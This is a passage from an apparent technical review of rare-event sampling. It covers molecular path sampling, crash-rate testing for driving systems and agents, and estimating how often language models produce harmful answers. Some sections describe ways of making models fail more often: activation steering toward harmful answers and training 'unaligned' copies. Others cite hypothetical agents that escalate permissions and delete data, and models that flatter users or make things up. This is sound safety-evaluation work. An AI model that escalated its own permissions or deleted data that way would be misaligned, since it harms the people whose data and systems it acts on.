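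Succeeding more often did not always mean covering more routes. Alanine dipeptide has two routes across its barrier. The averages and spreads that Liu, Wang and colleagues report imply that LaS-TPS found both in seven of nine runs, TPS-DPS in three, and FS-TPS in two. FS-TPS made a run much more likely to find a route, but most of its runs found only one.

A method can have a high success rate and still take the wrong route. *Transition Path Sampling Using Koopman Operators and Exit-Time Optimal Control* (2026) describes a landscape where only 1.8% of ordinary paths reached the target. All the TPS-DPS paths reached it, but they went over a high barrier. The paper's proposed method reached the target in 99.0% of paths and used the low-energy channel.

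Other models generate a complete path with both ends fixed, so success is guaranteed. Doob's Lagrangian (Du and colleagues, 2024) learns a distribution of such paths without simulating the molecule. *Functional Adjoint Sampler* (2025) treats each path as a continuous curve and trains a sampler for whole curves. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Sampling with Molecular Collective Variables* (2025) describes another approach, which reuses a model already trained to generate molecular shapes and searches for the most probable path between two of them. The most probable path alone is little guide to the event's total probability, which also depends on how many other paths there are.

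A path with fixed endpoints can still be unrealistic in between. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that Doob's Lagrangian produced paths for alanine dipeptide that collapsed towards a simple geometric connection, and that the Functional Adjoint Sampler gave less favourable energies for chignolin. They were comparing these models with their own, but they acknowledge that methods like theirs do not guarantee that a path reaches the target.

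The comparison measured success rates, energies and coverage. It did not measure the probability of the transition in the unaltered molecule. Calculating that probability would also require the weights of the paths.

### Learned committors

A network can also learn the committor and leave the target system's steps unchanged. One way is to start ordinary runs from many different states x, record y = 1 if a run reaches the event and y = 0 if it doesn't, and fit the network's prediction q(x) by maximising

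Σ [y ln q(x) + (1 − y) ln(1 − q(x))]

Some of the states must lead to both outcomes fairly often. If every run started from an empty sequence of coin flips, nearly all the labels would be zero. Path sampling provides suitable states because its successful trajectories pass through the whole range between ordinary behaviour and the event.

The learned committor can then improve path sampling. A shooting move that runs a molecule forwards and backwards from the cut point succeeds if the two ends reach different shapes. If the two directions are independent, the chance of this is 2q(1 − q), which is highest where the committor q is one half. A network that finds such states can reduce the number of failed moves. Jung, Covino and colleagues guided path sampling with a learned coordinate in *Machine-guided path sampling to discover mechanisms of molecular self-organization* (2023). *Correlation-Free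 Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) uses a learned committor to generate new cut points, with the aim of making successive trajectories independent.

In *Active Importance Sampling for Variational Objectives Dominated by Rare Events* (2020), Rotskoff, Mitchell and Vanden-Eijnden instead trained a network to approximate the committor without needing any record of successes. For a system whose motion is reversible, the committor is the function that changes least, in mean square, from one moment to the next, while staying at 0 in the starting region and 1 in the target. The network learns it by minimising this change. Nearly all the change happens in states that the system seldom visits, so they used importance sampling to collect enough of them.

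An inaccurate committor does less harm as the score in adaptive multilevel splitting than as a direct estimate of p. The dynamic form of the algorithm is unbiased for any score, so errors in the network affect only the variance of the estimate. Using the network's prediction for the starting state as the estimate of p can also introduce bias.

### Path sampling for neural networks

Path sampling can also train a neural network. In *Training neural network ensembles via trajectory sampling* (2022), Mair, Rose and Garrahan define a trajectory as a sequence of settings of a network's parameters, each a small random change from the one before. Nearly all of these sequences consist of networks that predict poorly, so a sequence of good networks is a rare event. The method tilts the distribution towards sequences with a low total error on the training data and uses path sampling to draw from the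 tilted distribution. The networks along one trajectory then predict together as an ensemble. Path sampling accepts or rejects each proposed trajectory using only the size of the errors, so it does not need the gradient that standard training follows.

The system being sampled can also be a trained network. Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with the molecules bound to it, and many of them start from random coordinates and remove the noise in small steps. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) treats these steps as a trajectory and samples it with shooting moves. As with text, the base probabilities cancel, so the acceptance rule depends only on a score for the final structure.

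Here the random numbers behind each step are continuous, so a move can change them slightly instead of redrawing them. The new noise is ρ × (old noise) + √(1 − ρ²) × (fresh noise) and has the same distribution as the old noise. With ρ close to 1, the new trajectory stays close to the current one, so a single move is less likely to lose a high-scoring structure.

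## Learned controllers and driving systems in simulation

A robot or driving system acts over time in a world that reacts to it, and engineers usually look for its failures in a simulator. Each simulated episode is a trajectory. Randomness can come from the environment (the shape of a road, a gust of wind), other agents (a driver who cuts in), or the controller's own policy if it chooses actions at random. The methods in this section steer the environment and other agents.

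In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) draw driving scenarios from a distribution P fitted to ordinary traffic. They run each scenario in a simulator and record the smallest time to collision, roughly the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if they carried on as they were. The tail probability is the chance that this time falls below a threshold. Because low values are dangerous, the score, as the term has been used so far, is the negative of this time.

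Each sample requires a full simulation. If a simulation takes one minute, the ten million plain Monte Carlo runs needed to estimate the probability of a one-in-100,000 event would take 19 years on one machine.

### Learning from weaker agents

Splitting and the cross-entropy method need a score that measures how close a run came to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used no such score and recorded only whether an agent failed. To guide their sampling, they used failures from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often.

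Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car round randomly generated tracks, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting posture, and a failure was a fall. After training on about 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. These falls were far too rare to learn from, but the agent had fallen many times during training. They therefore trained a network on the record of the whole training run to predict the chance of failure from the initial condition and the stage of training.

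The tester chooses only the initial condition x, and whatever happens afterwards stays random. This changes the ideal proposal. If f(x) is the probability of failure from x, the average squared contribution of a sample is

E_Q[w² 1_A] = Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x)

which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), not P(x)f(x). The square root sends more tests to moderately risky conditions. For the coin, suppose we can choose the first ten flips but the last ten stay fair. Choosing openings in proportion to P(x)f(x) gives a relative variance of 271, and the square root reduces it to 168, compared with 4,970 for plain sampling. No choice of openings can do better than 168, because the last ten flips are still a matter of luck.

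The algorithm draws initial conditions from P, which takes almost no compute, and accepts each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. It runs the agent only on the accepted conditions and weights the failures to correct for the selection. To find a single failure quickly, it can instead draw a batch of conditions and run the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk.

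| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate p within a factor of three, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate p within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. The savings for estimation (14-fold and 34-fold) are much smaller than those for search because a search needs only one failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion. Accuracy to within a factor of three is also a loose target, but it can be enough to choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed under plain sampling, so they could not be ranked that way. Choosing by the predictor-guided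 estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling.

This approach assumes that the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. The predictor must capture how failure rates compare across conditions, but it can get the overall rate wrong, since multiplying every prediction by the same constant changes neither the ranking of the conditions nor the proposal. Suppose half of the final agent's failures start from conditions that the earlier agents handled well, and that these conditions make up 99% of P but receive only 1% of the tests. Those failures will appear about a hundred times less often than under plain sampling. A run that misses them all will give about half the true probability, and nothing in the results will reveal the error.

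Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and offer some protection. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate risk, so fewer conditions are ruled out, and for the humanoid they used a network that raises its prediction for unfamiliar conditions. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures, so that the combined method never needs more than twice as many episodes as plain sampling. None of these measures would catch a new kind of failure that is too rare for plain sampling to find. The pattern did carry over in their tests, which they confirmed with 5 million plain episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid, but such a check is possible only when failures are not too rare.

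### Steering the traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues had a graded score, the time to collision, so they could use the cross-entropy method. They simulated two kilometres of the I-80 highway in California with six cars, one of which ran the controller under test. The other five drove according to neural networks trained to imitate drivers in videos of the same road. They randomized the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 weights of the imitation network, so each episode had slightly different drivers.

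Under the fitted proposal, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the proposal close to ordinary traffic so that the importance weights would stay stable with so many random quantities and the drivers would remain reasonably human. This also limited how much the proposal could improve on plain sampling. For a controller that used lidar (laser range-finding), the rarest event they tabulated had a probability of about 0.000012. With 100,000 simulations per method, the variance of the estimate for this event was 2.5 times lower with the fitted proposal than with plain sampling.

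Fitting the proposal took another 500,000 simulations. Using all 600,000 for plain sampling would have cut its variance sixfold, so plain sampling was the more efficient choice for this estimate. Fitting a proposal was more worthwhile for a camera-based controller, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. It took only 20,000 simulations, and with 50,000 more the variance at the lowest threshold was 6.4 times lower than plain sampling's. However, the estimates were lower than those from plain sampling at all four thresholds, and at one threshold the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. This may be chance, but the estimates could also be low because the proposal seldom produces one kind of accident.

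The choice of score also determined which accidents counted as the most extreme. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the tested car. Because a car is narrower than it is long, sideswipes got lower values than head-on or rear-end crashes, so the rarest events included many sideswipes.

### Neural bridge sampling

Two years later, members of the same group replaced the single fitted proposal with a sequence of tilted distributions. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, used

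ρ_k(x) = P(x) e^(−β_k max(0, γ − φ(x)))

where φ is the score and γ the threshold. The tilt penalises an episode for falling short of the threshold but does not reward it for going beyond, so as β_k grows, the distribution approaches P conditioned on failure. A population of samples moves from one distribution to the next by copying and Metropolis-type moves. The moves follow the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the scenario makes the episode more dangerous.

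The probability comes from the ratios of successive normalisers, each of which is

Z_k/Z_(k−1) = E_(k−1)[√(ρ_k/ρ_(k−1))] / E_k[√(ρ_(k−1)/ρ_k)]

Like the estimates in umbrella sampling, this estimate is accurate only if neighbouring distributions overlap. Adding more distributions would help but would require more simulations. Sinha and colleagues instead trained a neural network at each stage to map the samples onto a standard bell curve. The mapping is a reversible change of coordinates, so it leaves the normalisers unchanged, and it makes all the distributions similar, so they overlap well.

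The table gives relative errors over ten trials, with 50,000 to 100,000 simulations for every method. The last two rows leave out any bias.

| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fails to climb a hill | 0.000016 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 misses its landing pad | 0.000023 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 misses its landing pad | 0.00024 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
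| Racing agent 1 gets a very low score | 0.000025 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 gets a very low score | 0.0000095 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

A formal proof shows that the hill-climbing controller succeeds from any starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller sometimes failed. They report that splitting did worse than plain sampling on this task because the failures occupy a thin, irregular region. But they ran only ten trials, and plain sampling's 49% error was partly luck, since its expected error for this event is at least 79% with at most 100,000 simulations.

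The racing agents show why estimates of failure probability are useful. Their average scores were almost equal, 903 and 899, but the agent with the higher average was more than twice as likely to perform disastrously. Plain sampling with the same budget could not distinguish their risks of this.

The main practical obstacle is obtaining gradients. Each simulation is counted as producing both the score and its gradient, but many simulators supply no gradient. For the racing game, Sinha and colleagues had to fit a statistical approximation to the score and use the approximation's gradient instead.

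### Searching for the likeliest failure

Much of the testing literature looks for failures without estimating the total probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Adaptive stress testing, the best-known method for finding the most likely failure, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to control the disturbances in a simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results formed part of the case for certifying the system.

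The agent's reward at each step is ln P(step), the log-probability of the disturbance it chose. An episode that ends without a failure also incurs a penalty, which is usually larger the further the system stayed from failing. Over a failing episode, the rewards add up to ln P(x), so the best possible result is the single most probable failure. The reward in the previous section also included −ln Q(step), which made the policy reproduce all the routes to the event in proportion to their probability. Without that term, the search can settle on a single route.

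In the coin example, a perfect search would return only one of the 211 successful sequences, and the probability of that sequence is p/211. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on p. In a simulator with continuous disturbances, it gives no useful bound, because any exact sequence of real numbers has probability zero.

The penalty also affects whether the agent finds failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without a guide such as the distance between car and pedestrian, the agent may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause a failure. They instead use an exploration algorithm that does not need the distance.

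*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the disturbances were errors in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes, while an agent trained to choose the errors caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes. The agent's rate is not an estimate of the truck's collision probability, for which the experiment supports only the rule-of-three upper bound of 0.15% per episode under the assumed sensor errors.

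The collisions that the agent found were also similar to one another. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous sequences of errors found so far, caused nine collisions in 300 episodes. These were more varied than the agent's and, on average, far more likely under the assumed errors. The agent was meant to find the most likely failure, but it had not done so. Warner and colleagues judged that the truck could not have braked in time in four of the nine cases, and attributed the other five to the planner.

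### Crash rates for complete driving systems

Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) produced the most thorough recent estimate of a driving system's crash rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, they tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track and estimated 0.003 crashes per mile, about a thousand times the rate of human drivers in Michigan.

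Their companion paper, *Part I* (2026), explains how the simulator chooses which manoeuvres to make more frequent. At each moment it estimates which nearby vehicle is most likely to cause a crash, based on how often a human driver would make each manoeuvre and how dangerous it would be. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and leaves the other vehicles' behaviour unchanged. When no vehicle poses a risk, the proposal distribution is the same as ordinary traffic and the step contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the importance weight, so the weights do not compound over a long drive.

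The simulator estimates danger using a model of human driving instead of the system under test. This is another form of the assumption made by Uesato and colleagues. If the tested system crashes in a situation where a person would not, the simulator does not systematically make that situation more frequent.

The crashes were also fairly common, at about one every 330 miles, so plain sampling would produce a hundred of them in 33,000 simulated miles. For a system as safe as a human driver, a hundred crashes would take 33 million miles. Steering the sampling toward crashes becomes essential at that rate, but it has yet to be proved there on a complete driving system. The tests also exposed a fault that left the car stranded in a roundabout, and the developers fixed it.

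In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with industry practitioners, the practitioners said they already use some of these methods, such as subset simulation and Markov chains, in scenario testing, but that scenarios with many variables are a serious limitation. Outsiders have less information. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha ran what they call the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system, Comma AI's OpenPilot. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still described companies' disclosures about their testing as limited.

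### The error that no sampler removes

An estimate from a simulator differs from the real failure rate for two reasons:

estimate − p_real = (estimate − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real)

Better sampling reduces only the first difference. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with finite-sample guarantees, but such guarantees also apply only to p_sim.

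Rare events make the second difference worse, for the same reason that small errors in the distributions fitted to activations had such large effects. Suppose the real coin lands heads 55% of the time and our simulator uses a fair one. The chance of at least ten heads in 20 flips is then 75% instead of the simulated 59%, a modest error. The chance of at least 18 heads is 0.00093 instead of 0.0002, so the simulator is wrong by a factor of 4.6. A driving simulator has the same problem with less information, because its models of other drivers are trained mostly on ordinary traffic and a rare-event sampler is designed to put them in situations that the data hardly cover.

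Liu and colleagues adjusted how often simulated drivers overlook a neighbouring vehicle until the simulated crashes matched crash records. Human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles in the simulator, compared with 3.00 in reality. This agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked, and does not show that people would react to Autoware's mistakes as the simulated drivers do. The tests also gave Autoware the true positions of all objects, so they excluded every crash caused by faulty perception.

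The ratio of Autoware's crash rate to the human rate also depends on the human benchmark. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier account of the same simulation platform, reported 0.0042 crashes per mile for Autoware, about 2,000 times the human rate. More than half of the later drop from 2,000 to 1,000 comes from a higher figure for human crashes.

Testers can correct for a wrong scenario distribution, such as one with too little heavy traffic, without running the simulator again. They reweight the stored episodes to a better distribution, which works as long as the original proposal covered the situations that matter. Reweighting can't fix wrong physics or add events the simulator can't produce. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that a flawed simulator is still useful for finding dangerous scenarios, which engineers can examine one by one. But its flaws make the probability estimate less accurate, and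 Sinha and colleagues warn that such an estimate could make people overconfident in the system.

Measuring the gap between simulation and reality takes real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real trial of a robot with simulations of the same starting conditions, and uses the average difference to correct a larger set of simulations. In one experiment with 60 pairs, adding up to 700 simulations narrowed the confidence interval, but only to a limit set by that gap. In another comparison, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20% on average.

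Those experiments measured ordinary performance. The correction is much harder to estimate for rare failures, because the real trials will almost never contain one. If a robot completes 60 real trials without failing, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 5% on its real failure rate, even if the estimate from simulation is one in a million.

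## Language models altered to produce rare outputs more often

For a fixed prompt, all the randomness in a language model's answers comes from the model itself, so we don't need a simulator. We can also compute the exact probability of any text the model might write, which lets us use an altered copy of the model as the proposal distribution. We change the copy so that it produces the rare output more often, draw texts from it, and weight each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of text x under the original model and the copy.

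### Raising every failure by a similar factor

Yang and colleagues split the variance of such an estimate into two parts. Let r be the probability that the altered copy produces the event. Let D be the chi-squared divergence from the original model's failures to the copy's failures, ignoring all other texts. Then

relative variance per sample = (1 − r)/r + D/r

The term (1 − r)/r is large if the copy seldom fails. The term D/r is large if the copy makes some failures far more common but neglects others. The biased coins from earlier show both problems:

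| Chance of heads | r | (1 − r)/r | D/r | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.5% | 27 | 2.3 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 68% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 50 | 50 |

In 20 flips of a fair coin, 211 possible sequences have at least 18 heads. The ideal proposal makes each of these sequences 4,970 times as likely. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.99 makes 20 heads about 860,000 times as likely, but it makes each sequence with exactly 18 heads only 88 times as likely, and those sequences account for 90% of the event's probability under the fair coin.

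If an altered copy of a language model answers every request with one particular harmful sentence, it fails every time, but the resulting estimate is only the probability of that sentence under the original model. Estimating the total probability of failure requires a copy that makes every way of failing more likely, and by similar factors.

### Steering the activations

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first gave safety-trained models each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT many times, without any jailbreak. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model always chose the most likely token, and the percentage that produced at least one in 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

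| Model | Most likely tokens | At least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if the model were perfectly safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make errors, which also affect any probability estimated using a judge.

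One way to build a proposal is to average the model's activations over a set of safe examples and over a set of unsafe ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely, without any training. Stronger steering produces more failures but also moves the steered model further from the original, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

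They limit this in two ways. One is to draw each token from a mixture of the steered and original models' probabilities. If the original model's share of the mixture is α, P/Q for any single token is at most 1/α. But these limits multiply across tokens, so with α = 0.5, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle still reach 2¹⁰⁰. Picking one of the two models with equal probability for each whole answer would keep every weight at or below 2, as with the half-and-half mixture of the fair and 0.9 coins.

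The other way is to let the steered model generate only the first few tokens and the original model generate the rest. Every later factor in the weight is then 1, so the weights stop compounding. This should work well if the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses, but less well if an answer starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later, because the original model then has to produce the failure without steering.

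Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the share α and the switching point, based on answers generated with randomly chosen settings. They tuned the three values on 10% of the requests and used them for all 313. If the objective is averaged over requests without weighting, a request with a failure probability of 10% counts a thousand times as much as one with 0.01%, so the chosen values may suit common failures better than rare ones.

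With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 0.0001. They base their claim of 10 to 20 times fewer samples on these results, but it appears to leave out the computation needed to choose the proposal. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made things up in answer to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was clearest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

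The reference values are unreliable for rare failures. If the true probability is 0.0001, 10,000 ordinary answers contain one failure on average but have a 37% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison, so a request with a failure probability of 0.00001 has only about a 10% chance of being included. If it is included, its reference value is at least ten times the true probability.

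The comparison cannot verify much smaller estimates, such as the reported 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request. That value may be right, or the steered copy may have missed the ways Phi-4 actually fails.

### Training the weights

Steering requires examples of unsafe behaviour and enough failures to choose the settings. Yang and colleagues designed their method, Iterative Unalignment, for events too rare to supply either. It trains a copy of the model with a smooth substitute for the event, which they call a surrogate. Each training step draws a batch of texts from the current copy and adjusts its weights to increase the average of

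S(x) − λR(x)

Here S is the surrogate, R is a penalty for departing from the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the event that a particular token appears in the output, S is the same average log-probability that guided the chains in the test of path sampling, but now calculated with the copy. Every text gives a value of S and a direction for improving it, even if the token never appears. After training, the method draws fresh texts from the copy and weights them as usual. The event is still a yes-or-no condition, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier but does not change what it measures.

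The penalty is the KL divergence from the copy's next-token distribution to the original's, summed over the steps of the text:

R(x) = Σ over steps D(Q(· | text so far)‖P(· | text so far))

Because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, each step gives much more information than the single token drawn there.

As the reinforcement-learning example showed, this divergence hardly penalises a policy that misses a whole route to the event. Yang and colleagues use it anyway because the chi-squared divergence, which determines the variance directly, is hard to measure during training. The largest terms in the chi-squared divergence come from texts that the copy almost never generates, so most batches don't include any. When Yang and colleagues tried a chi-squared penalty, the importance weights spread over many more orders of magnitude.

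The right strength for the penalty, λ, depends on the event. With a weak penalty, the copy settled on a few outputs, and with a strong one, it seldom produced the event. The algorithm therefore adjusts λ as it runs, raising it when the effective sample size divided by the number of samples is below a target and lowering it when that ratio is above the target. Until 10% of a batch shows the event, the algorithm computes the ratio from the whole batch and uses a target of 0.5%. After that, it computes the ratio from only the texts with the event and uses a target of 10%.

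The early target can only weaken the penalty under this formula, because the effective sample size is never below 1 and so the ratio is always at least 0.8% with batches of 128. The later target is more demanding, but Yang and colleagues warn that it does not account for failures the copy has not produced.

### Results on events with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most were appearances of a single token, for which they could calculate accurate reference probabilities. Others required three tokens, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane.

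They asked how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference. By the rule of three, plain sampling needs about 3/p samples, and a single hit in that many samples gives an estimate of p/3. The table shows typical results for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The last column includes training time, and its value for Gemma-2 is a rough calculation from their measured running times.

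| Model and output length | Plain samples | Samples after training | Reduction in samples | Reduction in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 250,000-fold | 1,750-fold |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000-fold | 949-fold |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 135 million | 1,445 | 93,000-fold | about 2,400-fold |

On GPT-2 Small, the average saving in computing time for these events stayed above 800-fold even when the estimates had to be within a factor of about three. Nearly all the computing time goes to training, which took 213 seconds for ten-token outputs. GPT-2 Small could have produced about 46,000 ordinary samples in that time, so the method is slower than ordinary sampling for events that turn up within a few tens of thousands of samples.

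For the five tokens used to test path sampling, the trained copies produced the target token in 17% to 62% of outputs. All five estimates were within 36% of the reference, including the estimates for the three tokens that path sampling never found.

Yang and colleagues also used the same objective to train two more restricted versions, one with a single steering vector and the other with a fixed adjustment to the output logits. Both lost more of their advantage than the full method as the accuracy requirement tightened, probably because a fixed vector or logit adjustment cannot adapt to the text the model has written so far, whereas changed weights can.

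Events involving three tokens were harder. The largest reduction in samples was 2,090-fold (35-fold in computing time) when the tokens had to appear in a given order, and 196-fold (11-fold in computing time) when they could appear in any order. These events were more common than the single tokens in the table, which limits the possible reduction. But the any-order event with the largest reduction still needed 4,096 samples after training, far more than the much rarer single tokens, because the copy had to cover every order.

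### Finding a surrogate for a real failure

The token tests give the method an unusually good surrogate, since raising the probability of the token is almost the same as raising the probability of the event. Real failures are rarely this simple. Yang and colleagues consider an agent (a model that acts on a computer) that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. They suggest rewarding only the delete command. In many of the resulting texts the agent would not have gained the permissions, so these would not count as failures, but all the real failures would become more likely.

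A surrogate that is too broad wastes samples, and one that is too narrow can miss failures. For example, if the agent could delete data with several commands and the surrogate rewards only one of them, the copy may rarely use the others. The penalty does not restore the missing failures, so the estimate will usually be too low.

In a small test of such mismatches, Yang and colleagues trained a copy to produce one token and used it for related events. The error grew both when other tokens also counted as the event and when the event required additional tokens.

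Long outputs are another unsolved problem. The longest outputs in these tests had 50 tokens, whereas a model that reasons before answering may write thousands. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the weights to hidden reasoning and to conversations with several turns, but they tested neither. Although the formula is simple, small differences between the copy and the original would compound at every token.

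### Learning the value of each prefix

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo learns which partial texts are promising and uses this knowledge both to choose tokens and to copy particles. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, introduced a way to train it for language models. A twist function ψ estimates the expected future value of a prefix. If the value is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the perfect twist function is the committor. In the version that also steers tokens, each step uses

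Q(token) = P(token) × ψ(after)/K, with K = Σ P(token) × ψ(after)

weight = K/ψ(before)

The sum in K is over all possible next tokens. The perfect twist function gives the Doob transform, so every weight is 1 and no copying is necessary. If the twist function is imperfect, the weights correct the estimate, as they did for the learned critic.

Zhao and colleagues train the twist function ψ contrastively, raising its value for prefixes of texts with the desired property and lowering it for prefixes that ψ already favours. If the property is a rare failure, this requires examples of the very failure the method is supposed to find. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the same difficulty for any output that is unlikely under the original model. They repeatedly retrain the model to make such outputs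 more common, which gives the twist function more examples to learn from. To estimate a probability this way, we would still have to reweight the texts to match the original model's distribution.

Another remedy is to raise the threshold in stages, as splitting does, which Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng proposed in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). The coin example shows why stages help. About 132 of 1,000 sets of fair flips have at least 13 heads, which is enough to learn a twist function for that event. If that function were perfect, about 45 of the next 1,000 sets, sampled with it, would have at least 16 heads. A perfect twist function for 16 heads would then give about 34 sets in 1,000 with at least 18. Without stages, an average of only 0.2 sets in 1,000 would have at least 18 heads. Like splitting, this method requires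 a graded score.

Little evidence exists yet about how well learned twist functions work for rare failures. In the study that introduced weighted ensembles for language models, Liu and colleagues also ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo and activation steering on three StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 samples each.

| Request category | Reference probability | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Activation steering |
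|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0 | 0.6% |

These errors probably come more from poor tuning than from the limits of the methods. Both twisted sequential Monte Carlo and steering are meant to produce harmful answers more often than the unaltered model does, but twisted sequential Monte Carlo produced them less often on all three requests, and steering did so on two. For the rarest event, 1,024 ordinary answers would contain only two or three examples to learn from.

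Yang and colleagues tried a version without a trained twist function. It scored each prefix by generating short continuations and calculating the target token's probability along them. On ten token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of plain sampling. Repeated copying had left only a few high-scoring prefixes. The result shows that a reasonable score is not enough if copying removes most of the prefixes that could lead to the event, but it does not test the learned twist functions of Zhao and colleagues.

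### Examples and access

The three approaches have different requirements:

| Method | Examples of the failure | Access to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Needed to build the vector and choose the settings | Activations and token probabilities |
| Iterative Unalignment | Not needed, but requires a differentiable surrogate | Weights, to train a copy, and token probabilities |
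| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Needed to train the twist function | Token probabilities at every step |

All three methods need the original model's token probabilities to calculate the importance weights, so an outside tester whose interface returns only text cannot use them, even with a good proposal distribution from another source. Path sampling and weighted ensembles can work without token probabilities if the interface can continue a partial answer.

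The twist function can in principle be a separate network, so twisted sequential Monte Carlo doesn't have to use the original model's weights. Angell and colleagues hope that future proposals will likewise need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. A fixed opening would not be enough, because it would cover only failures that begin with those words.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

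In May 2026, researchers proposed a method called logit path extrapolation that avoids importance weights. It mixes the model under test with a less safe version of it, measures how often the mixtures fail, and extrapolates to the original. The mixture works on the logits:

logits(a) = a × (original model's logits) + (1 − a) × (less safe model's logits)

The mixture is the original model at a = 1 and the less safe one at a = 0. The method starts near the original and lowers a in small steps until at least half of the answers are failures. It then raises a back towards 1, measuring the failure rate at each step, until it finds no failures. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and reads off the line's value at a = 1.

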